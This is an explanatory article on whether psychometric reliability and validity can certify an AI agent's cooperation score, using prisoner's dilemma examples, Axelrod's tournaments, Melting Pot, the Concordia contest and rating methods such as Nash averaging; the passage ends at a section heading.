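# Can psychometric reliability and validity certify an AI agent's cooperation score when the score depends on its co-players?

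## What a cooperation score is and what a certificate could claim

A cooperation score summarises how well an AI agent does in games with other players. A tester puts the agent through a set of games, such as haggling over a price or deciding how much to pay into a common fund, with a chosen set of partners and opponents, and averages what it earns. Researchers use these scores to rank agents. A buyer or regulator might also want a certificate stating that an agent cooperates well enough to trade, negotiate or share work with others. Psychometricians, who study the testing of human abilities and traits, have worked for more than a century on when a test result can support such a statement. Their two main requirements are reliability and validity. Cooperation scores don't fit either requirement neatly, because the other players are part of the test and changing them can change the score.

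The focal agent is the agent under test. A co-player is any other player in the game, whether partner or opponent, machine or human. The pool is the set of co-players the tester uses, together with each one's weight in the average.

Scoring a strategy by its play against others goes back to the 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. According to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), it then became common to evaluate a new strategy by its performance in a round robin, where every program meets every other. That study ran 195 strategies through 45,686 tournaments. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a benchmark for trained agents, fills some seats in each game with the agents under test and the rest with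 bots they never met in training. Its score is the mean return of only the agents under test.

More recently, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reported a contest in which 25 teams submitted language-model agents for text-based scenarios such as organising a strike or negotiating an alliance between two villages. The score was the proportion of players in a scenario who ended up playing cooperatively, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rather than plain earnings. The average agent got 0.426. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) adds another game of this kind, a collective-risk dilemma in which a group of language-model agents that contributes too little risks losing what its members kept.

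### The formal definition

*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives the general form of an average-payoff score. It informally defines competitive social intelligence as the ability to get the best performance where other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence as the same ability where other agents share the same rewards. The formal treatment defines sharing strictly, so that two players are on the same team only if they receive identical rewards at every step. The two abilities can overlap, since players in a competitive game may form alliances. Both are abilities to perform, so an agent that is generous but earns little does not count as socially intelligent on this account.

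The full definition, put here in a lighter notation than theirs, is a sum over games, seats and company:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{g\in G} u_g\sum_{s=1}^{n_g} v_{g,s}\sum_{\ell\in L_{g,s}(\Pi)} w_\ell\,R(g,s,\ell,\pi)$$

It reads most easily from the right. $\pi$ is the focal agent, and $\Pi$ is the class of agents that supplies the co-players. $G$ is the set of games, and $g$ is one game in it, with $n_g$ seats, or "slots". A line-up pattern $\ell$ is a seating list with one seat still open, and $L_{g,s}(\Pi)$ is the set of all such lists for the game $g$ in which seat $s$ is the open one and members of $\Pi$ occupy the others. The focal agent takes the open seat, and $R(g,s,\ell,\pi)$ is the average reward per step that it can expect there. (It is an expectation because agents and games may both behave randomly.)

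The rest is weighting. $w_\ell$ says how much each possible company counts, $v_{g,s}$ how much each seat counts, and $u_g$ how much each game counts. If each set of weights adds up to one, then $\Upsilon$, a capital upsilon, is a weighted average of expected rewards. For a single two-player game in which both seats are alike, it shrinks to

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{c\in\Pi} w(c)\,R(\pi,c),$$

where $c$ is a co-player and $w(c)$ its weight. This is the cooperation score in its simplest form, and the pool is the pair of $\Pi$ and $w$.

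The expression is undefined without $\Pi$ and its weights. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore call social intelligence a "relative" property, and say that anyone who states it has to specify the other agents and the range of games. Their example of a complete specification is playing chess as White against an opponent drawn with equal probability from the ten best players in Spain. Very intelligent agents in $\Pi$ make a game easier when they are on the focal agent's team and harder when they are on the opposing team, so a stronger pool does not always make the test harder.

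The paper also separates the definition from a test. The sum may run over infinitely many games and line-ups, but a tester can play only a finite sample of them. The sampling probabilities, which set how often the tester draws each case, therefore need not match the weights, which set how much each case matters. A tester may have good reason to draw a low-weight case often, for instance because it is informative. The paper also lists requirements for a good pool, the most important of which is diversity.

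### Three strategies and one extra copy

A small example shows how much depends on $w$. Two players play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each choosing to cooperate or defect in every round. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The strategies are Always Cooperate, Always Defect, and Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Each strategy takes a turn as the focal agent and plays against a pool of all three, including a copy of itself.

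In a ten-round match against Tit for Tat, Always Defect scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, or 1.4 per round. Tit for Tat scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the rest, or 0.9 per round. The other entries follow directly from the payoffs.

| Focal agent | With Always Cooperate | With Always Defect | With Tit for Tat | Mean over the three | Mean with a second Tit for Tat |
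|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Always Defect | 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.47 | 2.20 |
| Tit for Tat | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.30 | 2.475 |

With equal weights, Always Defect leads. If the tester adds an exact copy of Tit for Tat as another co-player, Tit for Tat comes first and Always Defect last, even though the focal agents are the same and the pool contains no new behaviour. Adding a second copy of Always Cooperate instead would have the opposite effect, raising Always Defect to 3.10 and leaving Tit for Tat at 2.475.

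Let $t$ be the weight on Tit for Tat, with the other two strategies splitting the remainder equally. Always Defect then scores $3-1.6t$ and Tit for Tat scores $1.95+1.05t$, so Always Defect scores higher when $t$ is below about $0.40$ and Tit for Tat scores higher above that. The first pool has $t=0.33$ and the second has $t=0.50$. Both weights came from the number of programs on a list, not from any fact about the world.

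*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating "clone invariant" if adding a copy of an existing strategy leaves every rating unchanged. A plain average of payoffs lacks this property, which is what went wrong above. Averaging does offer a weaker guarantee, that a strategy earning at least as much as another with every co-player never ranks below it. In the table, Tit for Tat earns at least as much as Always Cooperate with every co-player, so no choice of weights can put Always Cooperate ahead. Tit for Tat and Always Defect each do better with some co-players, so their ranking depends on the pool.

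Marris and colleagues construct a rating that does not change when copies of a strategy are added, even in games with many players and partly shared interests. The rating measures the expected change in payoff from switching to a strategy when play has settled into a particular kind of equilibrium, rather than the payoff an agent earns with particular co-players. Measuring that payoff still requires specifying the co-players.

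Weights on a list of co-players are also open to manipulation. When a score averages over all the programs that enter, entrants have a reason to influence which programs enter. In 2004 a team from Southampton University won an anniversary edition of Axelrod's tournament, which had 233 entries, with a group of programs that could recognise one another by their moves. The win had a mixed reception, because the prisoners in the original prisoner's dilemma cannot communicate.

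### Reliability and validity

Both terms have standard meanings, for which the usual reference is AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement publish jointly. Reliability, roughly, is the share of the variation in scores that would persist if the tester repeated the test under conditions that count as equivalent. In the classical theory each test-taker has a true score, the average over endless repetitions, and reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of the scores actually observed. A value of 1 means that repetition changes nothing, and a value near 0 means that the differences between test-takers are mostly noise. (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use a formula of their own, based on the squared gap between a test result and the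 full value of $\Upsilon$.)

Reliability depends on which repetitions count as equivalent. Nothing in the three-strategy example is random, so rerunning it with the same pool always gives the same table and a reliability of exactly 1. Those reruns can't show how the score changes with different co-players. If each repetition instead draws three new co-players, each equally likely to be any of the three strategies, the score depends heavily on the draw. Always Defect comes first in 17 of the 27 equally likely draws, and Tit for Tat beats it in the other 10.

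Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of a score for a stated use. It is a property of the interpretation, so calling a test "valid" is incomplete without saying what the score is supposed to mean and who will act on it. An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out part of what it claims to cover, or because something irrelevant affects the score. Theorists dispute what else validity requires, but this working definition is enough to show the problem with the first ranking above. Always Defect leads with 2.47 points, which is correct as a statement about its earnings against those co-players but absurd as a statement about cooperation, since Always Defect never cooperates.

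Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo judge the prisoner's dilemma reliable but not valid as a test of social intelligence. It is the only one of the five games they examine that they mark as reliable. The game has no teams, so it cannot test cooperation among players who share a reward, and some simple strategies can hold any opponent to a poor result whatever the opponent does. Their reliability mark concerns how quickly short matches settle on a stable average, so it does not show that a score would stay the same with a different pool of co-players.

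### Four claims

A certificate built on a cooperation score could assert any of four things:

1. The agent obtains this score with this named pool, in these games.
2. The agent would obtain about the same score with new co-players of the same kind.
3. The agent has this level of cooperative ability, whatever pool the tester uses.
4. The agent will cooperate in deployment, with the people and systems it meets there.

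Claim 1 is the modest one, and for deterministic strategies it can be settled by arithmetic. For agents that behave randomly, it requires enough games to reduce the noise, and full disclosure of which co-players were used, in which version and with what weights. Disclosure must also cover the language model an agent runs on. In the contest that Smith and colleagues ran, every submitted agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams supplied only the code around it, so a score describes the code together with that model.

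For claim 2, the tester has to define a universe of co-players to which the score should apply, and treat the pool as a sample from it. It then matters whether the pool contains a second Tit for Tat because reciprocators are common in that universe or because somebody submitted the same program twice, even though the average score is the same in both cases. Some evidence suggests that scores don't generalize well. Several contestants told Smith and colleagues that their agents had done markedly better in the development phase than in the final evaluation, which used unfamiliar scenarios and co-players. Because both changed at once, the drop can't be attributed to the co-players alone.

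Claim 3 leaves out the pool altogether. Smith and colleagues come close to it when they write that their method measures "general cooperative intelligence". Such a claim holds only if agents compare the same way whichever co-players the tester uses, a property called invariance. In the small example, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat meet this condition because their order never reverses (at worst they tie), but Always Defect and Tit for Tat do not. One response is to hope that a statistical model can separate the agent's contribution from that of its co-players. Another is to argue that there is nothing to separate, because cooperation belongs to a pairing and not to either member. A third is to measure component abilities instead. Smith and colleagues also try this, and find that an inferred capability for persuasion is the main thing that distinguishes their best agents from a baseline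 agent.

Claim 4 is probably the one most buyers care about, and it needs evidence from outside the test. It can be true even if claim 3 is false. If the pool closely resembles the partners an agent will have in deployment, the score may predict its behavior there quite well even if the agent has no cooperative trait that is independent of the pool. An employer can similarly learn something useful from a trial shift without measuring a general talent for work. Claim 3 also doesn't guarantee claim 4, because an agent might have a stable ability to cooperate but not use it once the stakes, instructions or partners are real.

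## Choosing the co-players and their weights

Claim 2 is that an agent would score about the same with new co-players of the same kind. To certify it, a tester has to describe that kind before writing any bots or inviting any entrants.

Organisers tend to describe co-players broadly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, which announced the 2024 Concordia Contest for language-model agents, is typical. It defines cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, "across diverse environments and partners". It doesn't specify whether people count as partners, which language models the software partners run on, or how often each partner would appear. The "machine kingdom", the set of all possible agents, artificial or biological, is broader still. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo doubt that any test could cover it or that anyone knows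 what weights to give its members. They suggest a smaller, well-defined set, such as one with a cap on program size or computing resources.

The description should also give the proportion of each type of co-player. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or will come to dominate the road. The share could also change overnight if a competitor recalls its product. A usable universe for a haggling agent might be one-to-one price negotiations in English, where 70% of the buyers are human and the rest are software agents released in the past year.

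### Sampling, designing, or taking what exists

Once the tester has defined such a universe of co-players, the ideal is to sample from it at random with known probabilities of selection, because the tester can then use ordinary statistics to estimate how much the score would vary with another sample. But random sampling needs a list to draw from, and a complete list of the negotiating agents now in use is hard to imagine.

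Axelrod's tournaments used the programs people submitted as co-players. This takes testers little work, and because entrants are trying to win, their programs may contain tricks no tester would think of. But how common each strategy is depends on who chose to enter.

The other option is to design the co-players. A designed pool can include a rare but important type, such as a partner that cooperates until the last round and then cheats. But the pool has no sampling probabilities, so repeating the games only shows how precisely the tester has measured the score with those particular bots. The tester has to rely on judgement to generalise from them to the universe of co-players.

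Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo propose a formal test that assigns probabilities to whole sets of test cases rather than to each case separately, so a tester can favour varied sets over sets that repeat the same kind of opponent. Their notation also separates the agents under evaluation from the co-players, and they note that one could use separate sets for teammates and opponents.

### Which kinds to include

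Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo name the two ways a test's validity can fail. A test lacks generality if it leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, and it lacks specificity if it also measures something irrelevant.

A mixed pool of co-players helps test whether an agent's ability is general. If the co-players are too similar, a hard-wired policy can be optimal with them and useless with others, just as the chess computer Deep Blue was useless for anything except chess. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo would include random agents, agents with fixed policies, agents that learn, humans, and agents of both low and high social intelligence. Learning agents and humans are harder to use in practice. A fixed policy stays the same from year to year, but a learning agent may have changed by the second session, and human players cost money and get tired.

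Specificity asks whether the co-players matter to the result at all. Suppose two agents each solve their own maze, and the tester pays both of them the average of their two results. Their rewards now move together perfectly, but nothing social has happened. To detect such cases the paper defines an agent's reward dependency, which for a two-player game with identical seats is

$$RD(\pi)=\frac{\sum_{c\neq d}w(c)\,w(d)\,\Delta\big(R(\pi,c),R(\pi,d)\big)}{\sum_{c\neq d}w(c)\,w(d)}$$

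Here $c$ and $d$ are two different co-players, and $\Delta$ measures the difference between the focal agent's rewards with each. In the simplest version, $\Delta$ is 1 if the rewards differ and 0 otherwise, so $RD$ is the chance that swapping one co-player for another changes the reward. A related measure, action dependency, compares the focal agent's actions in the same way.

In the three-strategy example of the previous section, Always Defect has a reward dependency of 1 because it earns a different amount with each co-player. Its action dependency is 0 because it makes the same moves with all of them. Tit for Tat scores two thirds on both measures. A test of social ability needs high reward dependency, so a good pool of co-players has to produce it, even though it makes a cooperation score hard to certify.

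Choosing the co-players is also circular. To include co-players of high and low social intelligence, the tester must already know which are which, but the test is meant to measure social intelligence in the first place. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo report a recursive solution from earlier work, which starts with some distribution of agents, scores them against one another, gives more weight to the high scorers, and repeats. They add that it is not easy to derive a definition of social intelligence from this procedure.

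Selecting co-players by performance can produce opposite pools, depending on how the tester selects. When Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate had equal weights, Always Defect scored highest and Always Cooperate lowest. A tester who keeps only the top scorer gets a pool of defectors. A more cautious tester drops the lowest scorer and plays the rest again. Without Always Cooperate to exploit, Always Defect falls to 1.20 and Tit for Tat gets 1.95, so this tester keeps Tit for Tat.

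### Melting Pot: a designed pool

DeepMind's Melting Pot is the most fully worked-out designed pool of co-players. Each test scenario combines a "substrate", which is the physical game (the map, the objects and the rules of movement), with a "background population", which is the set of co-players. The first version, by Leibo and colleagues, had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

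Leibo and colleagues build the co-players in three steps. First, a designer decides how a bot should behave and writes a reward to teach it that behaviour. In Clean Up, a game where berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river, one bot cleans only when others are cleaning. If a single reward isn't enough, the designers train several simple behaviours and chain them with a few lines of code. Next, they train the bot, usually alongside others that resemble the agents it will later meet, because it also has to cope with strangers. Finally, they run each candidate with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended. Checking behaviour partly avoids the circularity, because a designer can recognise a bot that returns favours without knowing how socially intelligent it is.

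The benchmark also varies the proportion of background bots to agents under test. In a "visitor" test the bots outnumber the agents, so it mostly tests whether a newcomer can pick up the local conventions. In a "resident" test the agents are the majority, and it tests whether they keep cooperating in their usual way when a few unfamiliar bots are present. A third test, called universalization, fills every seat with copies of one agent. In one chemistry game, a population that did well in the other scenarios did badly in this one because some of its members had learned specialised roles that relied on others to do the rest.

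The choice between resident and visitor tests can matter as much as the choice of bots. Suppose five players each play the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with each of the others, and the only background strategy is Always Cooperate. A single Always Defect visiting four cooperators earns 5 points per round. Four copies of Always Defect hosting one cooperator earn only 2 each, because three of each copy's four matches are with another defector. Tit for Tat earns 3 either way, so it scores lower than Always Defect as a visitor and higher as a resident, even though the game and the background bot are the same.

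In resident tests, at least half of the other players an agent meets come from its own population, so no two agents face the same pool. A certificate would therefore have to list resident and visitor scores separately, or at least include the method used to combine them.

The developer of an agent can train in the game without limit but cannot see the background bots, the seating or the proportions. Leibo and colleagues found good reason for this secrecy. In two coordination games, some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did as well in training as their selfish counterparts. But with unfamiliar bots, their scores fell closer to those of a random agent, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them.

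### What the 2023 contest held back

Twenty-three teams took part in a 2023 public competition on four of the Melting Pot games. The organisers' report, *Melting Pot Contest*, gives the aim as testing how well agents adapt to novel partners in unforeseen situations. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists the 22 scenarios that entrants could see while developing their agents.

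| Game | Public scenarios | Kinds of co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest (berries grow faster if everyone plants one colour) | 3 | Planters of red or of green berries |
| Clean Up | 9 | Altruists, free riders, turn-takers, reciprocators |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 6 | Unconditional cooperators and defectors; bots that retaliate for good after one to three defections |
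| Territory: Rooms (players claim walls and can destroy them) | 4 | Aggressors, and bots that do nothing |

The list is varied, but nobody seems to have chosen its weights deliberately. A plain average over the 22 scenarios gives Clean Up 41 percent of the total weight and the eight scenarios with reciprocators 36 percent. Those weights may be about right for some universe of co-players, but they come from how many scenarios the designers made for each game.

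The organisers held back 51 further scenarios for the final evaluation and ran most submissions for 80 episodes on each. According to the appendix, these scenarios came from "the same distribution" as the public ones, with changes to features such as the number of bots, the mix of reciprocators and convention followers, and which side was in the majority. Good results on them therefore support claims about new co-players of a familiar kind, but give much less support to claims about unfamiliar kinds.

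The test was also not completely blind, because entrants received scores on a small sample of held-out scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and could still adjust their agents. Each team could then enter up to three submissions, and its best one counted. Taking the best of three inflates scores, though running 80 episodes per scenario should keep the effect small. The organisers said they would publish all the scenarios afterwards. Publication lets outsiders check a claim about a named pool, but it also means that those 51 scenarios can't be used as an unseen test again.

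The organisers labelled each of the 51 scenarios with the cooperative demands it made, using 16 labels such as forgiveness and teaching. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always appeared together, as did teaching and sanctioning, so no analysis of these results can tell apart the demands within either group. Several other demands occurred in only a handful of scenarios. After Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and demands that weren't associated with lower scores, seven remained. A long list of labels is therefore weak evidence of generality unless the tester also checks that the labels vary independently.

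### The Concordia Contest: designed bots, then rivals

The Concordia Contest extended the resident and visitor tests to language-model agents. A "game master", itself a language model, described in prose what each agent could observe and decided the outcome of the actions the agent proposed. The five settings were friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating a defence pact, and a reality show built from small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

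The organisers wrote background strategies modelled on the common human patterns of naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. During development, agents could benefit from cooperating with any of the co-players. The evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, and in some of these the organisers added co-players with whom agents could not cooperate beneficially, to see whether agents would notice.

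Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways. Their protocol uses the share of players who cooperate, but in their account of the contest they base the score on individual returns, which a language model assigned according to how each scenario turned out. The two match only where the design works and cooperating brings higher individual returns.

The contest drew 197 people, but only five of the submitted agents did clearly better than the "rational agent" baseline. The organisers ranked the field by Elo, the rating system from chess, then had the leaders play one another in a cross-play round. (The paper gives the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. Its cross-play tables list six names, the top five by Elo plus the baseline.) This amounts to one iteration of the recursive procedure, in which agents are scored against designed bots and the high scorers become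 the new pool.

Smith and colleagues also recomputed the rankings with voting rules. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked Pairs accepts the most decisive head-to-head results first and discards any later one that would complete a cycle. Iterative Maximal Lotteries finds a random mix of agents that no rival beats on average, places its members at the top, and repeats the process with the rest. An experimental variant applies the lotteries to single runs without averaging them first. The table gives each finalist's place, with "=" for a tie. The first five result columns give places among 26 entries, and the last two give places among the six finalists.

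| Agent | Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Single runs | Cross-play, Elo | Cross-play, three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 | 6 |

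The paper's main text says that the same three agents ranked highest under every ranking method, but this is true only of the cross-play round. In the evaluation phase, in2ai_megamind ranks at or near the top under every method, but most other placements depend on the method. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, ranks anywhere from second to thirteenth.

Changing the co-players made a larger difference than changing the formula. When its co-players were the other finalists, the leader among 26 entries finished behind the baseline by Elo and fourth of six by the voting rules. Some of this may be noise, since Smith and colleagues warn that Elo is unstable when agents are close together. The top five in the evaluation phase were only 26 points apart, which on the standard Elo scale means the first beats the fifth about 54 percent of the time. Still, certifying the leader after the first phase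 would have meant certifying an agent that then did poorly with the strongest partners available.

### Weighting rules that ignore duplicates

When nobody knows the right weights, one option is to derive them from the results. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this called Nash averaging. Its ratings are meant to be clone invariant, so adding copies of a task or an agent should not change them. Elo and plain averages do not meet this requirement. For agents that compete in pairs, the method works as follows.

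1. Take the probability $p_{ij}$ that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ and convert it into log-odds, $A_{ij}=\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$. This is positive if $i$ usually wins, and $A_{ji}=-A_{ij}$.
2. Imagine a "meta-game" in which two players each pick an agent, possibly at random, and the second pays the first $A_{ij}$.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither player gains by switching. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probabilities $q_j$ most evenly (the maximum-entropy equilibrium), which is unique.
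4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mix, $r_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,q_j$.

Three agents behave like rock, paper and scissors, and each beats one of the others 73 percent of the time, which is log-odds of about 1. All three deserve the same rating. If a second copy of rock is added, a plain average over the four agents raises paper to +0.25, because it now beats two agents, and lowers scissors to −0.25. The equilibrium weights are a third each for paper and scissors and a sixth for each rock, so every rating stays at zero.

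Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that testers could include every agent and task they had, with computing time as the only drawback. The choice of weights can also change a conclusion. Under Nash averaging, humans tied with the best programs of 2018 on the Atari video games, although those programs had seemed to surpass human players.

The method's drawback for a cooperation score is that it can rank cooperators by how they fare with a co-player that never cooperates. Games of cooperation aren't zero-sum, so the tester has to treat the co-players as tasks in a meta-game where one side picks the agent and the other picks the co-player that makes it score worst. In the three-strategy table, the second side always picks Always Defect, so that co-player gets all the weight, and the ratings are 1 for Always Defect, 0.9 for Tit for Tat and 0 for Always Cooperate. Adding any number of copies doesn't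 change these ratings.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes both parts of this complaint in general terms. Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and a rule that ignores copies of tasks gives testers no way to put more weight on the tasks that matter more. The paper turns to voting rules, and Smith and colleagues took their rule from the same family. If each scenario counts as a vote, a tester can give an important scenario extra votes, but a scenario duplicated by accident also gets extra votes.

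The deviation ratings of Marris and colleagues are not restricted to zero-sum games. An earlier extension of Nash averaging, the "payoff ratings" of 2022, was not restricted to them either, but it did not guarantee clone invariance.

However, if reciprocators really are common, a rule that treats them all as one co-player ignores how common they are. For a claim about a stated universe, it seems better to merge accidental duplicates and then weight co-players by their proportions in that universe. Clone-invariant ratings are more useful when there are no such proportions, or when entrants might add copies to the pool to influence the ratings.

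A weighting rule also can't make up for a missing kind of co-player. Suppose the pool contains only Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat, and the same two strategies are under test. Every match yields 3 points per round, so the two agents tie whatever the weights. Adding a single defector separates them, because Tit for Tat scores 0.9 points per round against it and Always Cooperate scores 0. Melting Pot and the Concordia Contest both have gaps of this sort. Melting Pot's co-players are trained bots and simple scripts. All the agents entered in the Concordia Contest ran on the same language model, and no humans played, so reweighting its results can't show how the winner would haggle with a person.

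## Testing every agent with every co-player: what current results show

A cooperation score is an average over a pool of co-players, so a tester can't tell from the score alone whether a different pool would have ranked the agents differently. To find out, the tester first needs a table with one row for each focal agent, one column for each co-player, and the focal agent's mean payoff in each cell.

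### Building the table

Every agent has to meet every co-player, which statisticians call a fully crossed design. If one developer tests its agent with patient hagglers and another uses impatient ones, the first agent may earn more because it haggles better or because its co-players were easier, and no later calculation can separate the two explanations.

Each cell needs repeated games, from both seats if the seats differ. The tester should record the number of games and the mean and spread of the results, and use the same random seeds in every row so that all agents get the same random draws. The co-player's score is also worth recording. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, ranked the programs in Axelrod's first tournament by total points and again by how many co-players each one outscored. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10,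 and in a 2004 tournament the correlation was −0.45.

Self-play results belong in a separate column because each agent plays a copy of itself, so the co-player differs in every row. An agent may do badly in self-play because it plays poorly, or because it plays well but its copy is a poor partner.

In games for more than two players, each column is a full line-up of co-players, and the number of line-ups grows quickly. With five models and six seats, a focal agent could face 126 combinations of models in the other five seats. An experiment that never mixes more than two models in one game covers 21 of them.

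### Reading the table

To compare two agents, $a$ and $b$, subtract one row from the other:

$$D(c)=R(a,c)-R(b,c)$$

As before, $R(a,c)$ is what agent $a$ earns with co-player $c$, and $D(c)$ is the difference between the two agents' earnings with $c$. If $D(c)$ is the same for every co-player, the rows are parallel. A more generous co-player then raises both agents' earnings equally, so every pool gives the same ranking and the same gap. If $D(c)$ varies but never changes sign, the pool affects the size of the gap but not the order. If $D(c)$ changes sign, the rows cross, and the ranking depends on how much weight the pool gives each co-player.

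In the three-strategy example, Always Defect scores 2 points more than Tit for Tat against Always Cooperate and 0.1 more against Always Defect, but 1.6 less against Tit for Tat, so which of the two scores higher depends on the co-player. Tit for Tat, however, scores at least as high as Always Cooperate against all three.

Chance also produces crossings. Two equally good agents will differ slightly in every column, sometimes one way and sometimes the other, so in a wide enough table their rows will almost certainly cross. A crossing is only convincing if the positive gap and the negative gap are both large compared with their standard errors. (The standard error of a cell is the spread of its results divided by the square root of the number of games.)

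### How two programs decided Axelrod's first tournament

Rapoport and colleagues print the full table for Axelrod's first tournament, in which 14 submitted programs and one that moved at random played matches of 200 rounds. Eight of the entries were "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last moves of a match. Here are four of those eight, with some of the columns averaged together. Apart from Tit for Tat, the programs are named after the people who entered them.

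| Focal program | With the eight nice programs | With Graaskamp | With Downing | With the other five | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 599 | 597 | 597 | 317 | 504 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 599 | 310 | 601 | 361 | 500 |
| Nydegger | 599 | 433 | 158 | 381 | 486 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 599 | 319 | 200 | 371 | 478 |

The nice programs cooperated with one another and scored about 600 points each time, so more than half of the columns do not help rank them. Their order depends largely on Graaskamp and Downing, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Without Graaskamp, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have won with an average of 514, ahead of Tit for Tat on 498. Without Downing, Nydegger's would have won with 509. With both removed, Tit for Tat would have come eighth, behind all the other nice programs.

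Whether Tit for Tat earned more than each of those seven programs depended on the co-player. It earned more than all seven when paired with Graaskamp and less than all seven when paired with the random program. Even the random program, which placed last, earned more than Tit for Tat did with four of the 15 co-players.

Rapoport and colleagues also divided the field into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit for Tat won 11 percent of these contests, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 percent.

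### Changing the entrants

Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, and Tit for Tat won again. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to work on modern computers and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63 percent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. The result of the single historical run therefore depended partly on luck, even with a fixed pool of programs.

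They then added programs from a modern library, trying every possible set of one, two, three or four newcomers out of 209, which makes about 78.8 million tournaments. Tit for Tat won 85 percent of those with one newcomer, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four. But when all 209 entered at once, Borufsen's program did best of the original entries, in sixteenth place, and Tit for Tat finished below it.

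A few new programs among 63 can't change an average much. The original field also suited Tit for Tat unusually well. Entrants knew it had won the first tournament, many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it, and the programs cooperated 75 percent of the time. Many of the co-players were also nearly redundant. Axelrod had picked five programs and predicted every program's overall average from its scores with those five alone. In the rerun, scores with the same five still accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the averages.

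Repeating a tournament with the same strategies can't show how a strategy's standing depends on the field. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 176 strategies played the same tournament 50,000 times and Tit for Tat never won. Those repetitions leave little doubt about its standing in that field, but it had won in the field of 63.

*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* varied the set of competing strategies much more. Each of about 11,400 trials used between 3 and 195 randomly chosen strategies, which played one another under four sets of rules: matches of fixed length, matches with occasional random errors, matches that could end after any round, and matches with both random errors and an uncertain end. A strategy's normalised rank is 0 if it wins and 1 if it comes last.

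Under the standard rules, the top strategies ranked very consistently. The best one, trained by an evolutionary algorithm, had a median rank of 0.007, or about second place in a field of 150. The top 15 all had medians of 0.075 or better, and most of their results were near the top. Tit for Tat's median was 0.34, according to an earlier version of the analysis by Glynatsi and Knight (2020), *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*.

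This is the best evidence that ranks can survive a change of co-players, but two features of the design helped keep the ranks stable. The average field contained about half of the library, so any two fields had many members in common. Ten of the top 15 had also trained on strategies from that library, so their co-players were familiar.

Changing the rules changed the ranking more. The leader under standard rules came ninth when there were occasional errors and fell out of the top 15 when matches also had uncertain endings. The study concludes that no strategy did well everywhere, with a few partial exceptions. One of these, a program trained in matches with errors, finished in the top four under all four sets of rules.

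### Five language models and a common fund

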